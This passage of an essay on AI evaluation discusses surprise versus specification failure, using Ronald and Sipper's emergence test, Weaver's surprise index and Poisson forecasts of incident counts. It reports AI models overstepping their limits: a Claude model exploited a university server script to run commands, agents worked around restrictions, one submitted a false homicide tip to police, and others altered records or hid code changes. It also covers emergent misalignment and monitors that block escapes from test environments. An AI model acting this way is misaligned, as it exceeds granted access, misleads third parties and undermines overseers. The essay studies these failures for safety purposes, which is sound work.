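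The server case took more skill. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it ran into an error. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file it requested, and used the script to read the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, and it used them to finish its calculations. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

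Whether these actions were unexpected depends on how detailed the forecast is. Anthropic had reported more serious security incidents in July and September, so by October few people there were probably surprised that a model had worked around a restriction. But nobody had predicted that this model would attack that university's script, and nobody at the company noticed another of the incidents for more than two months.

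Cases also move between rows of the table as people learn more about them. In a set of case studies on its alignment blog, Anthropic argues that once researchers can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The first such failure surprises observers. After many more, researchers may be able to forecast how often they occur to within a few per cent, but each one still violates the specification.

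### Where the specification is silent or contradicts itself

The incident that went unnoticed is hard to classify as either a surprise to an observer or a failure to meet a specification. Anthropic had given Haiku 4.5 the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned several kinds of action, including logging in, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not ban submitting forms in general.

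On a literal reading, the model complied, though a false tip about a murder is arguably destructive, since it could waste an investigator's time or throw suspicion on a passer-by. Under the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, we don't need to settle what "destructive" means. Nobody at Anthropic wanted false evidence sent to the police, so this was a failure, and the instructions had a fault of omission. The omission was also foreseeable in the legal sense, because a careful developer sending an agent to do tasks on random live pages would ask what happens when one of them has an important form.

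Search Engine Journal reports that, based on its transcript, the model seemed to be making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. This affects how the failure should be fixed, but it was a failure either way. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, but they still objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide.

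A specification can also contradict itself. Suppose the refund policy contains the rules "accept every unopened item within 30 days" and "never refund sale items", and a customer returns an unopened sale item after ten days. The agent breaks the second rule if it pays and the first if it refuses, so neither response meets the specification. Its behaviour may still be very easy to predict. If it has refused 95 of the last 100 such requests, a 95% forecast that it will refuse the next one is sensible, even though the policy doesn't determine whether refusing is correct.

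Researchers have looked for such gaps in the specifications that AI developers publish. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests. They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five violated it on the same request 5 to 13 times as often where the models' answers differed most. Some requests brought two principles into conflict, such as assuming that a user has good intentions and restricting dangerous information.

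Disagreement between models suggests that a specification has a gap, because each model may fill the gap differently. It is weaker evidence when the models come from different companies, which trained them to follow different documents. The three models used as judges also agreed only moderately about what complied. This limits the study, but it is also what one would expect if the text is unclear.

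*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a less demanding standard, that a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own models judge its answers. It took more than 100 statements from developers' specifications and generated requests to test each one. Across 16 models from six developers, compliance differed by up to 20%. Models therefore don't always follow their specifications, but a developer can pass the test with a vague specification and a lenient judge.

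The October 2026 incidents show another kind of contradiction, between the behavioural specification and the training objective, which a reader could not find in the document alone. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence": when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. An order to finish a task conflicts with a restriction that makes finishing impossible, unless the specification also includes an instruction to give up. Even then, the model may have learned the opposite in training. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Those environments rewarded behaviour that the specification forbids.

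### A test that requires surprise

Surprise has a formal role in research on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and robots. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that their colleagues called any unexpected behaviour emergent and then stopped looking for its cause. They proposed that a system should earn the label only if it meets three conditions:

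1. Design: the designer built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
2. Observation: an observer who fully understands the design describes what the whole system does, in another language.
3. Surprise: the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer.

The criterion is how hard the observer finds it to get from one description to the other. Momentary surprise isn't enough, because people are easily surprised.

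Langton's ant is one system that passes. It moves around a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and when it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends forever in one direction, though nothing in the rules suggests one. Ronald and colleagues say that a wall-following robot fails, because anyone who knows it has one program for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles can work out what it will do. The researcher Luc Steels had called the robot's wall-following emergent under a different definition, which requires only that describing the behaviour takes a new category.

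Their most awkward example is a simulated flock of birds. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their heading and stay near them. The flock flows around obstacles as a real one would. When this first appeared in 1987, it was a clear case of emergence. Ronald and colleagues think it may no longer pass the test, even though the program has not changed, because the technique is now so common in computer graphics that nobody is surprised.

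This gives "emergent" another sense, which refers to an observer's reaction but still doesn't mean "unpredictable". The surprise in this test comes from being unable to explain a behavior, and a person can predict a behavior without being able to explain it. Someone who has watched Langton's ant build a highway once can confidently forecast that it will build one again, and may still have no idea why.

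### The mail cart and the litter robot

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, went on to distinguish three grades of surprise and illustrated the first two with invented robots.

The first robot is a cart that delivers office mail by following painted lines on the floor. The client wants it to visit certain areas on every round, not get stuck, and leave people room to walk. The engineer designs a track layout to meet these requirements, and needs only geometry and some experience with carts to know how the cart will behave. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprise", and it is what conventional engineering aims for.

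The same client then orders a robot to clear litter from the office floors at night. The engineer produces it by artificial evolution, in which a program tries many variants of the robot's controller and keeps the ones that work best. Tests show that the robot picks up 72% of the litter. The company president is delighted and pays, but the engineer is privately amazed and can't explain the robot's strange paths in terms of its sensors and motors. If the company wants a different disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", meaning surprise that stays within known bounds.

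Ronald and Sipper's *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* describes "surprising surprise", in which the observer is completely taken aback, as almost always bad news in engineering. Its example is an imagined face scanner for a city hall that uses a neural network to spot known troublemakers. The scanner recognizes 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance, where the lighting is different. The engineer can identify the lighting as the cause but can't say what went wrong among the artificial neurons, and can only retrain the network on site.

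These grades describe how well the observer understands the system, not whether it succeeds. A mail cart whose track misses the same office on every round fails every day without surprising anyone. The litter robot leaves 28% of the litter behind, which is a failure if the president wanted clean floors but not if the president wanted fewer cans to step over, and nobody wrote down which it was. Ronald and Sipper think this kind of vagueness is unavoidable when people want "smart" machines to do things they can't fully specify but will recognize when they see them.

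A language model is mostly like the litter robot. Its developers can measure its success rate, often quite precisely, but cannot derive that rate from its weights. A rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others. The scanner's 98.5% was a sound estimate for faces under laboratory lighting, but the engineer used it as a forecast for faces under any lighting.

### Rare events and surprising ones

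An evaluator who wants to use surprise as evidence has to separate it from rarity. The mathematician Warren Weaver did this in *Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise* (1948). Any particular hand of 13 cards in the game of bridge has a probability of about 1 in 635 billion. Yet every deal produces such a hand, and the players are not amazed. Weaver's explanation is that the other possible hands were just as improbable. An event is surprising only if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of what might have happened instead. He measured this with an index:

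surprise index of event i = (Σ pⱼ²)/pᵢ

The index's numerator is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes, which is the expected probability of the outcome. The denominator is the probability of the outcome that occurred. For a bridge hand, both are 1 in 635 billion, so the index is 1, the same as for heads on a fair coin. If the coin also has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on its edge, that outcome has an index of about 500,000.

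The distinction matters for language models because the exact wording of nearly everything they write is improbable. If a model gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability of about 40%, the whole reply has a probability of around 1 in 10⁴⁰. A customer who receives it has no reason to be surprised by the wording, since any other wording was about as unlikely.

A reply can be surprising once someone sorts the replies into groups. Suppose the agent pays valid claims 99.9% of the time and withholds payment otherwise. A withheld payment then has an index of about 1,000. The index depends on the grouping, so the evaluator must choose the groups before looking at the replies. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily make any reply look very surprising by describing it in enough detail.

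### Five cases when two were expected

The same caution applies to counts. Return to the evaluator who expects two invalid refunds in 100,000 conversations. If the refunds occur independently, the probability of exactly n is very close to

e^(−2) × 2ⁿ/n!

which is the Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. It gives these results:

| Invalid refunds | Chance of at least this many | Weaver's index for exactly this many |
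|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 5,400 |
| 35 | about 5 × 10⁻³¹ | about 5 × 10²⁹ |

Five cases are two and a half times the forecast, and would look bad in a report to the shop's owner, but even if the forecast is correct, five or more will occur in about one period in 19. Thirty-five cases can't reasonably be bad luck, so the forecast must be misspecified, meaning that its model of the system is wrong. The mismatch for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was roughly this large.

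The count alone doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The rate may be higher than two, or the evaluator may have been right that two was the best single guess but wrong to treat it as certain. If the evaluator had instead assumed that the rate followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, the chance of n or more cases would be (2/3)ⁿ. That is 13% for five cases, which makes five even less remarkable, but only about one in 1.5 million for 35.

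The assumption of independence can matter more. Suppose invalid refunds occur only when a fault in the order database causes a batch of 35. An average of two per period then means about one batch every 17 or 18 periods, and the chance of at least one batch in a given period is 5.6%. The evaluator's average would be right, and 35 refunds would be no more surprising than five were before. After a large surprise, an evaluator should therefore first read the cases to see whether the refunds came from the same minute, which suggests a batch, or from different weeks, which suggests that the rate is wrong.

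Watching many categories also produces false alarms. An evaluator who correctly forecasts an average of two cases in each of 20 categories has a 66% chance of seeing five or more cases in at least one of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the evaluator would have to wait for eight cases in a category before rejecting that category's forecast. Waiting does little harm if the misbehaviour is using a browser as a calculator. For serious misbehaviour, the shop should act on the first case, because the specification forbids it however many cases were forecast.

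### Expectations recorded beforehand

All these calculations need a forecast made before the result. Afterward, people tend to remember having expected the result, or to exaggerate how shocking it was. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers write down their expectations before calling anything emergent, which would turn the first step of their test into "Design (Expectations)". A few AI studies have done something close to this.

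*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that mixed real ones with invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Because they did not know which results were real, hindsight could not affect their answers. However, their ratings can't be scored as forecasts because they are not probabilities.

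In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. He reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Progress on resisting deliberately misleading images was slower than they had predicted.

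The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked in 2022 whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records gave this a probability of 2.3%, and specialists in AI gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A single event is weak evidence against a forecaster, because someone who correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 2.3% chance has a 90% chance of seeing at least one happen. This result and Steinhardt's together are stronger evidence that forecasters in those years underestimated AI progress in mathematics.

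None of those mathematical surprises was a failure, because the systems solved the problems they were set. The malicious answers were both a surprise and a failure. The two cases can't be distinguished using only the record of who expected what, and a list of specification violations would have omitted the mathematical surprises.

### Whether surprise is only psychological

Surprise is arguably a poor basis for a risk assessment. It varies with the observer, as the simulated birds show, and it wears off with repetition while the harm continues. An evaluator can also avoid surprise by predicting nothing definite. For example, an evaluator who predicts anywhere from zero to 1,000 invalid refunds won't be surprised by the total or learn anything from it.

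The objection is right that a system can surprise observers without having failed, and can be unsafe without surprising anyone. A developer who investigated only surprising behaviour would ignore every violation that observers expected.

But surprise does provide information about the observer's model of the system, which people rely on when they decide what to test and which safeguards to build. A well-informed engineer's surprise is therefore more useful than a new customer's. For example, if an agent that has always refused refunds turns down a valid claim, a new customer may be surprised and learn something about the agent. An engineer who already knew about the refusals would instead be surprised if the agent suddenly paid a valid claim, and would learn that their model of it was wrong in some way, even though the payment was correct.

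Ronald and Sipper recommend this use. They want the label "emergent" to trigger a strict review of how a company tests a product before launch. Evolved robots and neural networks need more testing than conventional designs because they are not based on theories whose limits engineers know. With rigorous testing, more of the surprises happen on the engineer's premises instead of the customer's. They still take time and money to deal with, but they are less likely to hurt anyone.

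AI developers and testers now do something similar. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of leading models were catching top researchers off guard. The UK's AI Security Institute responded by building controls on when agents can reach the internet during its tests and monitoring to block malicious agents as they act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

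Unexpected internet access is not always caused by the model. Anthropic searched the records of its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its isolated environment, but it did find that models had made use of environments people had set up wrongly. In those cases the alarm would have been correct, and the testers were wrong to believe that the environment was closed. Anthropic also found, in its September assessment of the earlier security incidents, that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

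Evaluators should be as suspicious of unexpectedly good results as of unexpectedly bad ones. Suppose an evaluator forecasts 35 invalid refunds and the automatic grader finds two. If the forecast was correct, the chance of so few is about one in 2 trillion. The agent may have improved, or the grader may have stopped detecting invalid refunds after the shop changed the layout of its receipts. The evaluator can find out which happened by checking a sample of refunds by hand.
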